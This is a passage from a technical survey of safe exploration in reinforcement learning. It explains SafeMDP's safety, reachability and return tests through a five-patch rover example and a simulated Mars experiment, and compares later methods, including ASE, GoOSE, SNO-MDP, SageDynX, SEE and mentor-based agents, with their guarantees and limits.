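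The 2025 norm-estimation method and the function-based method recalculate the certified set from the current lower bounds. A bad seed therefore drops out of the set once its lower bound falls below the threshold. If it was the only seed and no other points have been certified, the algorithm has no points left to try.

Adding seeds makes more decisions reachable, as the five-point example in the previous section showed, but the safety of each seed is another assumption that could be wrong. If an expert is 98% sure of each of five seeds, and the risks are independent, the chance that all five are safe is about 90%. Choosing a smaller δ does not raise that probability, because δ covers only errors that occur when the user's assumptions are true.

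## How does SafeMDP make sure there is a way back?

SafeMDP applies SafeOpt's method to an agent that has to travel. To take a reading from a distant patch, a rover has to drive there, and every patch on the way has to be safe. After the reading, the rover has to continue from that patch, which limits where it can go next. Turchetta and colleagues therefore test whether the agent can get to a state and whether it can get back, in addition to SafeOpt's test of whether the state is safe.

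The agent has a complete map of moves but has to estimate the safety function f from noisy readings.

### Three tests for a new state

Suppose S is the set of states that the agent may already visit. Turchetta and colleagues write each test as an operator, a rule that turns one set of states into another:

- The safety operator gives the states that readings from S, accurate to within ε, can show to be safe. It uses the same Lipschitz rule as SafeOpt's ε-reachable set.
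- The reachability operator gives the states that the agent can enter from S with a single action.
- The returnability operator gives the states from which the agent can get back into S, in any number of moves, while passing only through states that meet the safety test.

Each result also includes S itself. A new state joins S only if it appears in all three results.

To apply the third operator, the agent searches the map backwards from S. It adds every safe state with an action that leads into S, then repeats this step with the enlarged set until it finds no more states to add.

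When a state joins S, the agent can take readings there and may learn that further states are safe. The agent then applies the tests again. Because the number of states is finite, S must eventually stop growing. The final set depends on the seed set S₀ and the accuracy ε, and Turchetta and colleagues treat it as the largest set that any algorithm can classify as safe.

### Five patches of ground

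A small world shows how the tests interact. It has five patches:

- A and B lead to each other.
- B also leads to C and to E.
- C leads only to itself.
- E leads only to F, and F leads to A.

The rover starts at A, the only seed, where it can also stand still. The threshold h is 0, and f changes by at most 1 per metre. B is 1 metre from A. C and E are each 1 metre from B and more than 1 metre from A. F is 1.5 metres from A and 1.8 metres from B. All five patches are in fact safe, and the true value of f is 1.8 at A and 1.4 at B.

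The table shows the lower ends of the confidence intervals at A and B as the rover takes readings. A patch is certified if it has passed the safety test and admitted if it has passed all three tests.

| Stage | Lower end at A | Lower end at B | Certified | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | A | A |
| After readings at A | 1.2 | – | A, B | A, B |
| After readings at B | 1.2 | 1.1 | A, B, C, E | A, B |
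| After more readings at A | 1.6 | 1.1 | A, B, C, E, F | A, B, E |
| At the next update | 1.6 | 1.1 | A, B, C, E, F | A, B, E, F |

At the third stage, the rover knows that C and E are safe to be in, and it can reach either from B in one move. SafeMDP does not let it enter C because C leads only to itself. More readings cannot change this, so SafeMDP will never admit C.

E fails the return test at this stage for a different reason. The map shows a way back through F, but the rover does not yet know whether F is safe. When the lower end at A rises to 1.6, the rover can certify ground 1.5 metres away, including F. It then has a certified route from E through F to A, so it may enter E even though it has never visited F. It admits F one update later, because it can reach F only from E and the reachability test covers only one move ahead.

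A conference reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper asked why an agent has to be able to return to safe states if it is always in a safe state. The answer is different for patches C and E. At C, the rover would be safe for ever but learn nothing more about the rest of its world, so the return test protects only its ability to explore. At E, before certifying F, the rover would have no move that it knows to be safe. If F turned out to be a steep bank, the rover would have to drive onto it, so at E the return test also protects safety.

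The test is stricter than safety alone requires. If C led to a plateau of a million safe patches where the rover could move freely, SafeMDP would still not let the rover enter, because no route leads from there back to A.

It can also rule out a trip that would have been safe. Suppose F were 2 metres from A and more than 2 metres from B. Even a perfect reading of 1.8 at A could not certify F. A reading at E might, since E is closer, but the rover may not enter E until it has certified F. The rover would therefore never enter either patch, although the whole loop from A through B, E and F is safe. An accuracy of 0.4 has the same effect on the original map, because the reading of 1.8 at A can then certify only patches within 1.4 metres. In either case, exploration is complete under SafeMDP's guarantee with A and B alone, because the final set that defines "complete" also leaves out E and F.

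### Choosing where to measure

In each cycle, SafeMDP updates the certified and admitted sets, then finds the expanders, which are the admitted states where a good reading might certify something new. It picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, goes there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading. It stops when there are no expanders left or when all their intervals are narrower than ε.

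SafeMDP explores only to find out where it can safely go, whereas SafeOpt also tries decisions that might be the best. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, a later paper by the same researchers (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause), says that existing algorithms learn about the safety of all decisions to make sure they converge. A rover using such an algorithm to reach a particular rock would spend much of its time surveying ground irrelevant to the trip.

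The most uncertain expander may be at the far end of the map. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it gains the most from each reading but can mean long drives between readings, and one reviewer worried that the robot might shuttle between two distant places. The theorem limits the number of readings but does not directly limit the driving. A shortest path never visits the same state twice, so each drive takes fewer moves than there are certified states, but that can still be thousands of moves on a large map.

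The drive may pass through states that the agent has certified but not yet admitted. The paper's prose describes a search for paths among admitted states only, but its pseudocode and proof use the whole certified set. The search needs the whole set because, if the way home from E ran through two new patches instead of one, the agent would admit only the first at the next update. A search limited to admitted states would then miss the safe way home.

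### What the theorem needs and what it promises

The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The number of states is finite.
- Each action leads to one definite state, and the agent knows which.
- SafeOpt's assumptions about the safety function and the noise hold, so the user again has to know L and B.
- The seed set is not empty, every seed is safe, and the agent can get from any seed to any other without leaving the seed set.

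SafeOpt does not need the conditions on known moves and connected seeds. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) describe known or deterministic transitions as a common restriction in earlier work on safe exploration.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent passes through is safe, including those on the way to a reading. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, after a finite number of readings the admitted set contains every state that is safely reachable with accuracy ε, and no state that the agent could not safely reach even with perfect readings.

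The safety proof works up from the seeds. If all the confidence intervals are correct, the lower end of the interval at a certified state never exceeds the true value there, so the Lipschitz bound ensures that any state certified from it is also safe. The proof that the agent never gets stuck works back from any admitted state. That state passed the return test when it was admitted, so it has a safe route to some state admitted earlier, which has a safe route to one admitted earlier still, and so on back to a seed. The reachability test gives a similar chain from a seed to any admitted state. The agent can therefore travel between any two admitted states by going back to a seed, crossing to another seed if necessary, and going out again.

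That crossing is why the seeds have to be connected. Suppose the user of the five-patch world knows that C is safe and lists both A and C as seeds. C then counts as admitted from the start, without having passed the return test. Once the rover has certified B, it can choose C as its next target, drive in and get stuck there, even though both seeds are safe to be in.

In SafeOpt's five-point example, adding a second seed at the far end made every point reachable. SafeMDP allows separate seeds like these only if the seed set also includes the states between them. The set A, B, E and F would meet the condition, but A and E alone would not. Turchetta and colleagues say that a single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself, such as a patch where the rover can stand still.

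In SafeMDP, the risks of return routes don't add up over a mission, as they can in Moldovan and Abbeel's method, because a single δ covers all the certificates at once. If the certificates are correct, every route works every time, so a hundred trips round the loop are no riskier than one. The disadvantage is that a wrong certificate can be impossible to avoid later. SafeOpt can skip a decision that has begun to look doubtful, but under SafeMDP a rover at E has to drive over F.

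The number of readings in the theorem is finite but enormous. It is the smallest t for which

t / (β_t · γ_t) ≥ 8N / (ε² · log(1 + 1/σ²)),

where N is the number of states that are safely reachable with perfect readings and σ is the bound on the noise. The width β_t and the information γ_t are the same as in SafeOpt's theorem. For the four patches A, B, E and F, with ε = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula requires more than 650 million readings, even if we ignore B and set γ_t to 1.

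Each step of the algorithm takes little computation, since searching a map for routes is much easier than solving the linear program of Moldovan and Abbeel. Turchetta and colleagues say their safety guarantees are similar, but two reviewers pointed out that the experiments include no comparison with the earlier method. Wachi and colleagues' later comparison in a grid world measured reward rather than computing time.

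### A crater that the map does not show

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data with a resolution of 1 metre. They divided the 120 by 70 metre area into 8,400 squares, and the rover could drive up, down, left or right from each one.

In the rover's map, every drive to a neighbouring square succeeds, as if Mars were flat, and only the safety function accounts for danger. This function depends on the drive as well as the place, since a slope that is harmless on the way down may be too steep on the way up. SafeMDP therefore treats each action as an extra state between the square the rover leaves and the square it enters. The value of a drive is the height of the first square minus the height of the second. With squares 1 metre across, the threshold is −tan 25°, or about −0.47 metres.

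A drive from a height of 10 metres down to 9 has a value of 1, well above the threshold. The drive back has a value of −1, so the rover may fail to climb back up. If every way out of a hollow involves a climb like that, the rover cannot return through safe drives, so the return test stops it from entering. The rover can therefore learn from its height readings which moves are irreversible, even though SafeMDP assumes a known map. This works because only steepness could trap this rover, and a model of heights can predict steepness. Loose sand on a crater wall might trap a real rover on a slope that the model predicts is gentle enough.

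The slope limit greatly affects which terrain could trap the rover. Turchetta and colleagues assume that their rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the threshold at 25 degrees to be cautious. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, modelled on the same vehicle, could climb only about 5 degrees, so a hollow with 15-degree sides could trap it but would be ordinary terrain for Turchetta and colleagues' rover.

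In their experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel ruled out drops steeper than 45 degrees, whereas the newer experiment's safety function sets no limit on drops and gives bigger ones higher values. The return test would stop the rover from driving off a cliff only if there were no way back up, so the rover could still drive off one with a gentle path back up round the side.

### What happens without each test

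The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill it could not climb in one corner of the area and a crater it could not leave in another. Each method ran for 525 readings or until the rover first attempted an unsafe drive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe drive |
| Safety and return tests, no expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
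| Safety test, no return test | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| Return test, no safety test | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe drive |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe drive after some exploring |

As the five-patch world would suggest, the rover without a return test got stuck almost immediately because it did not check for a way out before entering an area. It never violated the safety threshold or tried to climb a steep slope, so counting only violations would miss this failure.

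The rover without a safety test had the opposite problem. It checked that it could return, but on a map where every drive succeeds, that check rules nothing out, and the rover took a path across the crater's edge. In this experiment, the return test is useful only when it is limited to drives that the safety test has certified, because it has no information of its own about the crater. Turchetta and colleagues conclude that neither requirement is enough alone.

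The version without expanders kept both tests but always measured the most uncertain safe drive, whether or not the measurement could show that more drives were safe. It was as safe as SafeMDP but much slower, so expanders made exploration faster here, not safer.

SafeMDP stayed on the safe ground around the crater. Some drives closer to the edge were also safe, but certifying them with the model would have required more data. The results come from one area and one starting point, and most of the comparison methods are SafeMDP with a part removed. These results are good evidence that each part has an effect, but they don't show how often the whole method would succeed on other terrain.

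They also depend on settings that the researchers adjusted by hand. The Gaussian process assumed that heights stay strongly correlated over about 14.5 metres, that their standard deviation is 10 metres before any readings, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres. Turchetta and colleagues say they had to tune these settings so that the rover would stay safe and still explore a reasonable amount, and that a finer grid would have allowed more cautious settings. A reviewer asked how anyone could find good values on unknown terrain and how sensitive safety was to a poor choice. On a real mission, operators might not discover that the settings were not cautious enough until the rover got stuck.

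The experiment departs from the theorem in two further ways. The rover certified a drive directly from the lower end of that drive's confidence interval, and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also fixed β at 2 for the whole run. In the paper's formula, the interval extends √β standard deviations on each side, so about 1.4 standard deviations, or 2 if β stands for the multiple itself. With a failure probability of 5%, the theorem would require at least 488 standard deviations for the 525th reading, and the rover could hardly have moved with an interval that wide.

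Turchetta and colleagues explain that guaranteeing safety over many steps together makes the agent very cautious, because each step beyond the known safe ground uses up part of the allowed chance of failure. With their fixed value, they aim instead for safety in each iteration separately, which they say is also what Moldovan and Abbeel assumed. Over 525 iterations, even small risks in each one can add up. The threshold was also 5 degrees below the slope the simulated rover could climb, so its safe run depended on that margin and on well-chosen settings as well as on the return test.

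## What if the agent does not know where its actions lead?

SafeMDP searches a map of moves for a way back, so a mistake in the map can make it wrongly conclude that the agent can return. In the five-patch world, the rover may enter patch E because the map shows a drive from E to F. If that drive ends in a ditch, the rover is stuck even if it has judged the slope of every patch correctly. Averaging over possible maps lets Moldovan and Abbeel's agent work without a definite one, but it also means accepting some risk that the agent cannot return.

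The problem is harder when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the drive from E to F usually works, but 2% of the time the rover slides into the ditch. Within a hundred trips round the loop, the rover has about an 87% chance of ending up there. To stay safe indefinitely, an agent has to know every possible outcome of each step on the way back, including rare ones, and be able to get home safely from all of them.

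### Unknown moves without chance

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents whose actions always have the same result in the same state, but who learn that result only by trying. They assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If action a′ in state s′ led to state s″, then action a in state s must lead to somewhere within a distance of

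L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′)

from s″. The Lipschitz constants L_s and L_a limit how much the result can change with the state and with the action. Each past move gives one such circle, and the true result lies where all the circles overlap.

A state joins the safe set if some action there is sure to lead into the set, wherever in the overlap the true result lies. The agent takes only actions whose possible results are all in the safe set. It also knows from the start how to travel between any two seed states, so it can always return to where it began.

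Suppose a rover on a row of numbered patches, one metre apart, knows that patches 0 to 10 are safe. It also knows that the command "west" took it from patch 10 to patch 9. If L_s is 1, the same command at patch 11 must take it to patch 8, 9 or 10. All of these are safe, so the rover can add patch 11 to the safe set before going there. If L_s is 2, the command might instead leave the rover at patch 11. The rover can't rule out getting stuck there, so patch 11 stays out of the set.

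This guarantee has no failure probability, so the agent is certain to stay safe if the constants are high enough. Setting them too high only slows the agent down. But the constants are hard to justify where firm ground ends, because the same command can work on one patch and fail on the next.

Bıyık and colleagues also don't use a safety function. They define a state as safe if the agent can get from it to the seed set. The user therefore doesn't have to measure safety, but any harm the agent can come back from counts as safe, such as a drone hitting a bystander and then returning to hovering.

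### Practising the way back

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm by Roderick and colleagues, handles random outcomes. Its agent knows the reward for every action in advance, and a negative reward marks an action as dangerous. But it does not know where its actions lead, so an action that looks harmless can leave it unable to avoid danger later. For example, a tightrope walker who has just lost balance is not yet hurt but has no safe move left. In SafeMDP, by contrast, the agent knows where every drive leads but not which patches are dangerous.

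ASE maintains a set of state-action pairs, each an action in a particular state. The set is closed if every action in it can lead only to states where the set also contains an action. An agent in a closed set with no dangerous actions can therefore avoid danger forever. Roderick and colleagues also require that, after any action in the set, some policy can reach the seed set with probability 1 without taking a dangerous action. This excludes what they call "safe islands", such as patch C in the five-patch world.

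To enlarge the set, ASE takes all the harmless actions whose outcomes it knows precisely enough and applies three tests:

- The agent must be able to get to the action from the current set.
- At least one possible outcome must lead back towards the current set.
- Every possible outcome must leave the agent with an action that has passed the tests.

ASE repeats the tests until no more actions drop out, because removing one action can cut off the way back from another.

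The second test requires only one helpful outcome because the third test covers all the other outcomes. Suppose a climb out of a hollow succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the rover at the bottom. The climb passes because the rover can keep trying. If the climb also has a 2% chance of ending in the ditch, it fails the third test.

The agent can apply the third test only if it knows every possible outcome, and no finite number of tries can rule out an arbitrarily rare one. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the user knows a number τ such that every possible outcome has probability at least τ. Once the total error in the agent's estimate of an action's outcome probabilities is less than τ, any outcome the agent has never seen must have probability below τ, and so cannot happen.

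With 20 states, a τ of 2% and a failure probability of 0.1% for the action, the paper's formula requires more than 400,000 tries. About 340 tries would be enough for a 99.9% chance of seeing an outcome with a 2% probability at least once. The formula requires far more tries because it bounds the error in all the probabilities together, while the safety test needs only a list of possible outcomes.

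The agent cannot collect this data on the dangerous action, so it practises on a similar one. The user supplies an analogy by specifying which outcomes of the two actions correspond and how much their probabilities can differ. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. If a step has the same effect on both ropes, what the walker learns on the low rope also applies to the high one. But if wind blows only between the buildings, the analogy is wrong, and more practice on the low rope will not reveal the mistake.

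The walker has to practise turning round and coming back as well as crossing. Roderick and colleagues assume that whenever the agent could safely add an action, there is a way back from it on which every unfamiliar step closely resembles one the agent can already practise. They need this assumption for good performance, because without suitable practice the agent might never be able to enlarge its safe set. They also assume that the agent can travel between any two states in the set reasonably quickly, because it may have to practise far from where it will use what it learns.

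Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This guarantee is much stronger than a fixed limit on the risk at each step, because that risk would add up. The theorem also limits the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy that always keeps a way back. This limit is polynomial in the size of the world, 1/τ, the travel time and other quantities, though Roderick and colleagues say they did not try to make it tight.

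The tests of ASE used two simulated worlds. One was a grid with five islands of safe squares, which the agent could jump between. The other was a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces, where a bad jump could make a dangerous state unavoidable some time before the agent reached it. In the game, the agent could apply what it learned on one stretch of ice to another. The table shows how many unsafe states each method reached on average. The three comparison methods used the same analogies but had no safety rule.

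| Method | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE (optimistic, explores mainly towards the goal) | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy (sometimes acts at random) | 915 | 768 |

Roderick and colleagues also restricted R-max and ε-greedy to ASE's certified set. These versions also reached no unsafe states, but took many more poor actions than ASE before settling on a good policy. In these tests, the certified set therefore kept the agent safe, and ASE learned faster because of how it chooses what to practise.

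### Exploring only what the task needs

ASE first plans as if actions with uncertain outcomes will turn out well. If the plan uses actions outside the certified set, ASE explores only as much as it needs to certify those actions and the way back from them. Two other methods also explore selectively, but like SafeMDP, they assume that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and that the agent already knows it.

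Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) as an add-on for algorithms that ignore safety. The outside algorithm proposes a decision, such as driving to a particular rock. If the decision is in the certified set, GoOSE allows it. Otherwise, GoOSE takes safe readings informative about that decision until it can certify the decision or rule it out. The outside algorithm then makes another proposal.

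To avoid hopeless proposals, GoOSE also keeps an optimistic set of decisions that might still prove safe. It calculates this set the same way as the certified one, including the return test, but uses the upper ends of the confidence intervals instead of the lower ends. Before taking another reading, GoOSE repeats the tests until the certified set stops growing. In the five-patch world, it would admit E and F in the same update, while SafeMDP would need two updates.

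*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) treats both the reward and the safety function as unknown. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first enlarges the certified set, much as SafeMDP does, and then looks for the most rewarding policy inside it. Separating the two steps simplifies the second, because the agent no longer has to consider uncertainty about safety once the set is fixed.

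Wachi and Sui also add a test for ending the first step early. The agent plans as if certified states earn the lowest reward the data allow and all other possibly safe states earn the highest. If this plan never leaves the certified set, certifying more states would not help. For example, if the rover has certified a site worth at least 4 points a step, and no other site could be worth more than 3.5, it has no reason to leave the certified set unless it can find a shortcut to the site. Wachi and Sui prove that the agent still reaches a nearly optimal policy. They also offer a faster version that considers how likely each state is to be safe. This version is just as safe, but the proof of near-optimality does not cover it.

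Unlike SafeMDP's theorem, theirs counts the steps the agent spends travelling, so its bound is multiplied by the diameter of the world. They define the diameter over the whole map, so a single dead end such as patch C makes the bound infinite, even if the agent never goes near it.

### Plans that end in a safe place

Some systems, such as a car at full speed or a drone in mid-turn, cannot pause to take readings. Engineers often control them with model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. They require every plan to end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the predictive controller cannot find a new plan, it follows the old one into the terminal set.

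Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by between 4 and 8 metres per second every second. It needs between 25 and 50 metres to stop. If the terminal set consists of the states in which the car is standing still on the track, every plan has to leave 50 metres of clear road. Once the car has learned that its brakes achieve at least 6, about 33 metres is enough, and it can follow plans that it previously had to reject, without ever having to drive back to where it started.

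*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2018 method by Koller and colleagues among those that predict all the states an uncertain system could reach. According to the paper, predictive control can usually keep such systems safe without resets, but does not guarantee that they will learn enough to perform well.

Their own method uses Gaussian processes to model the dynamics, the rule for how the system moves. The agent carries out a plan only if the plan obeys the safety limits and ends in the terminal set under every version of the dynamics within the confidence bands. Among these plans, it looks for one that, under at least one version, passes through a state where the model is still very uncertain.

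The agent may not reach the intended state, because it does not know exactly how the system moves. If it ends up close to that state, it gets the measurement it wanted. If it ends up far away, its model must have been wrong somewhere along the route, and the agent has just collected data there. It can learn in these ways only a finite number of times, so eventually it has no safe plan left from which it could learn much.

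Prajapat and colleagues call the result "maximum safe dynamics exploration". It means that the agent can certify essentially every truly safe policy that meets three conditions:

- The policy ends in the terminal set within the planning horizon.
- It stays at least a margin ε inside the safety limits.
- Small changes can turn it into a policy the agent has already certified, and every policy in between is also safe.

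The last condition excludes separate regions of safe policies, which SafeOpt cannot reach either. The margin ε cannot be arbitrarily small, because random disturbances limit how precisely the agent can learn. Small errors can also grow during a plan. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby paths. With an error of 1 millimetre per step, after 50 steps the system can be off course by up to 5 centimetres if L is 1, and 1.16 metres if L is 1.1.

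A second algorithm, SageDynX, learns only as much as its task requires. It compares the highest reward that any possibly safe plan could achieve with the minimum reward that its best certified plan guarantees, and stops exploring when the two are close. While exploring, it makes each new plan from the system's current state. It always has a plan to reach the terminal set, but rarely has to use it.

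In simulated car racing and drone flight, SageDynX followed the reference path much more closely than a controller that explored first and performed the task afterwards. Its total error, measured relative to a controller that knew the dynamics exactly, was about ten times smaller than that of the explore-first controller. The car's controller took about 32 milliseconds for each calculation, fast enough for real-time use.

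The theorems require the user to know a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, which raises the same difficulty as SafeOpt's B. The user must also supply the first terminal set, and the agent must be able to get from any state in it to any other. This connectivity requirement is much like the one on SafeMDP's seeds. The safety guarantee has no time limit, but the performance guarantee covers only the length of one plan.

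### An equilibrium between the zone and the model

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study safe exploration in which the agent need not be able to return to any particular place, because they assume that each run can begin in any state. Their model lists every state to which each action might lead. A "feasible zone" is a set of state-action pairs in which the agent can obey the safety limits for ever, whichever of the listed states it reaches.

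Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) alternates between two steps. The first finds the largest feasible zone that the current model allows, and the agent tries every action in it. The second uses the results to shorten the lists of possible outcomes for actions outside the zone, by deleting any outcome that would require the dynamics to change faster than a Lipschitz constant L permits. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, in which the agent can collect more data.

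At equilibrium, neither step changes anything, because the zone is already the largest the model allows and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and that, with finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium. But the zone at equilibrium may be far smaller than the truly safe zone.

In a simple simulated system with a position and a speed, the true L was 1.73. The table shows how much of the truly feasible zone SEE found using different values of L.

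| L supplied by the user | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An L that was 10% too high only added two rounds of exploration, but with an L that was 16% too high, SEE missed almost the entire zone. Similarly, when the region that the agent understood at the start was slightly smaller, SEE found only 0.44% of the zone.

Yang and colleagues advise users to start with a high L and lower it until the method finds a reasonable solution, keeping it at or above the true value. But as with SafeOpt, users cannot confirm from safe data that L is still high enough.

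Finding the most precise model is also NP-hard, so SEE uses a faster test that misses some outcomes it could delete. The agent stays safe, but its final zone can be smaller. In a pendulum experiment, the zone stopped growing before it covered everything that was truly feasible, and Yang and colleagues give the faster test as one possible reason.

### Runs that have to end where a reset is possible

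SEE assumes that resets are available, but some systems can lose the ability to reset. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) gives the example of a batch chemical reactor, which operators can often reset only before an irreversible reaction occurs. The paper's method therefore learns both the probability that the system stays safe during a run and the probability that it can be reset at the end. The method tries a new way of controlling the system only if its estimates show, with high confidence, that the first probability is at least 1 − ε and the second is at least 1 − ξ.

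The risks that both promises allow can add up. The safety condition applies to each moment separately, so if ε is 10%, a different tenth of runs could be unsafe at each of ten moments, and every run would be unsafe at some point. The risk of losing the reset grows with the number of runs. The strictest setting in the experiments was a ξ of 10%, which over ten independent runs allows a 65% chance of reaching at least one state that the operators cannot reset the system from. This is harmless in a simulation, but in a real reactor it could end the experiment. The method also needs many runs of each control to estimate these probabilities, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues do not analyse how large the certified set will become.

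The table compares these methods with the earlier ones. Each guarantee holds only if what the user supplies beforehand is correct.

| Method | Known beforehand | Return condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A belief about where actions lead | One return policy gets home with an average probability of at least λ | Each plan is safe at level λ |
| SafeMDP | The map of moves, connected safe seeds, L and B for the safety function | A certified route leads back to states already admitted | With probability 1 − δ, no unsafe states and full exploration to accuracy ε |
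| GoOSE | As for SafeMDP | As for SafeMDP | With high probability, no unsafe decisions while it certifies or rules out each proposal |
| SNO-MDP | As for SafeMDP, plus a norm bound for the reward | As for SafeMDP | With high probability, no unsafe states and eventually a near-optimal reward within the safely reachable area |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Lipschitz constants for the moves, routes between the seeds | Some action is certain to lead back into the safe set | The agent can always get back to the seeds |
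| ASE | Rewards and dangerous actions, analogies, τ, a connected safe seed set | Some policy gets back with probability 1 without a dangerous action | With probability 1 − δ, no dangerous action ever and near-optimal behaviour on all but a limited number of steps |
| SageDynX | Safety limits, norm and noise bounds for the dynamics, a first terminal set | Every plan ends in the terminal set under all plausible dynamics | With probability 1 − δ, no violations and near-optimal reward over one planning horizon |
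| SEE | Safety limits, possible outcomes of each action, L for the dynamics, resets to any state | None, but the agent must be able to stay within the limits for ever | No violations, and a zone that grows until it reaches equilibrium |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | Some safe and resettable controls, smoothness bounds | Each run ends where a reset is possible, with probability at least 1 − ξ | With high confidence, safe at each moment with probability at least 1 − ε |

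## Can a mentor replace the need to return?

An agent that learns only by acting has to take a harmful action to find out that it is harmful. If the agent can ask a mentor first, it can learn this without taking the action. In Heaven or Hell, the agent only needs to ask once, at the first step. The mentor picks the action that leads to Heaven, so the agent loses nothing and doesn't need a way back from Hell.

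The simplest way to use a mentor is to ask once in each state and copy the answer from then on. If the mentor always does the same thing in the same state, the agent performs exactly as well as the mentor and never asks more questions than there are states. SafeMDP's simulated Mars terrain has 8,400 squares, so a rover there would ask at most 8,400 questions, however long the mission lasts. But a state has to include everything that affects what happens next. If the rover's battery level matters and has 100 possible values, there are 840,000 states. If the rover measures its position and battery precisely, it may never be in the same state twice, and would then have to ask at every step.

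### A mentor who is safe but unskilled

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the mentor and observes what the mentor does. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

A mentor can meet this standard and still be bad at the task. If the task is to choose among ten slot machines and no choice does lasting harm, a mentor that picks at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to it would earn only the average payout of the ten machines.

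The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, and then draws again. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane mentor never takes a fatal one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the mentor.

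Suppose a rover at the rim of a crater has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the crater has a ramp, driving in is the best action, and the mentor drives in with a probability of at least 0.1 each time. Under the second, there is no ramp and the mentor always stays on the plateau. If the rover delegates to the mentor and the mentor drives in, the second hypothesis must be false, and the rover is in a crater that it can leave. Each time the mentor stays out, the first hypothesis becomes less likely. After 44 such delegations its probability is at most about 1%, so the rover has learned that the crater is very likely a trap without entering it.

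With a discount factor of γ, Kosoy's agent in effect plans over a horizon H of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. As H grows, the average regret per step shrinks as H^(−1/4) and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). Ignoring all other factors, a horizon of a million steps gives about 32 delegations and an average loss per step of about 3% of the maximum reward.

But the other factors are large. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 4 actions, ε is 0.1, and the theorem's measure of how bad a recoverable mistake can be is 10. The regret bound is then about 137 times higher. Even ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss only when the horizon exceeds about 350 million steps. The bound also grows faster than the number of hypotheses. The theorem requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered, and it covers only finite numbers of hypotheses,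 states and actions.

### Asking for a trial run

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) considers a different kind of help. The agent specifies a policy and asks a helper for a roll-out, a trial run of that policy from the agent's current state. The helper does not need to know what the agent should do, but it must be able to test the policy without harming the agent. The tilted test surface that NASA's engineers built for Opportunity served much the same purpose.

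In a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm's "active regret" after T steps grows as √T, and the number of steps it requests in roll-outs grows as log T. Ignoring constants, these are about 1,000 and 14 for a million steps. The algorithm also did better than R-max and UCRL in some simple grid worlds.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that these bounds depend on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to T, so the guarantee is weakest where a permanent mistake would do the most harm.

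### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, which need not be MDPs. The agent takes the most probable worlds until they make up more than a fraction β of its belief, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It sometimes defers to a mentor, at random, when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it always defers when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

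Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually has at least as much value as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. A rover already stuck in a crater would meet this standard, as it would meet asymptotic optimality.

Their second theorem covers the way into the crater. Take any event that has never happened, within a broad class of events that a program can recognise. The agent's list includes a world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen so far can count against this world more than against the real one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps it in mind and leaves the event to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

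(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world, and c is the prior probability of the doomed copy divided by w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100, limiting the risk to 5% takes a β of 0.9999995.

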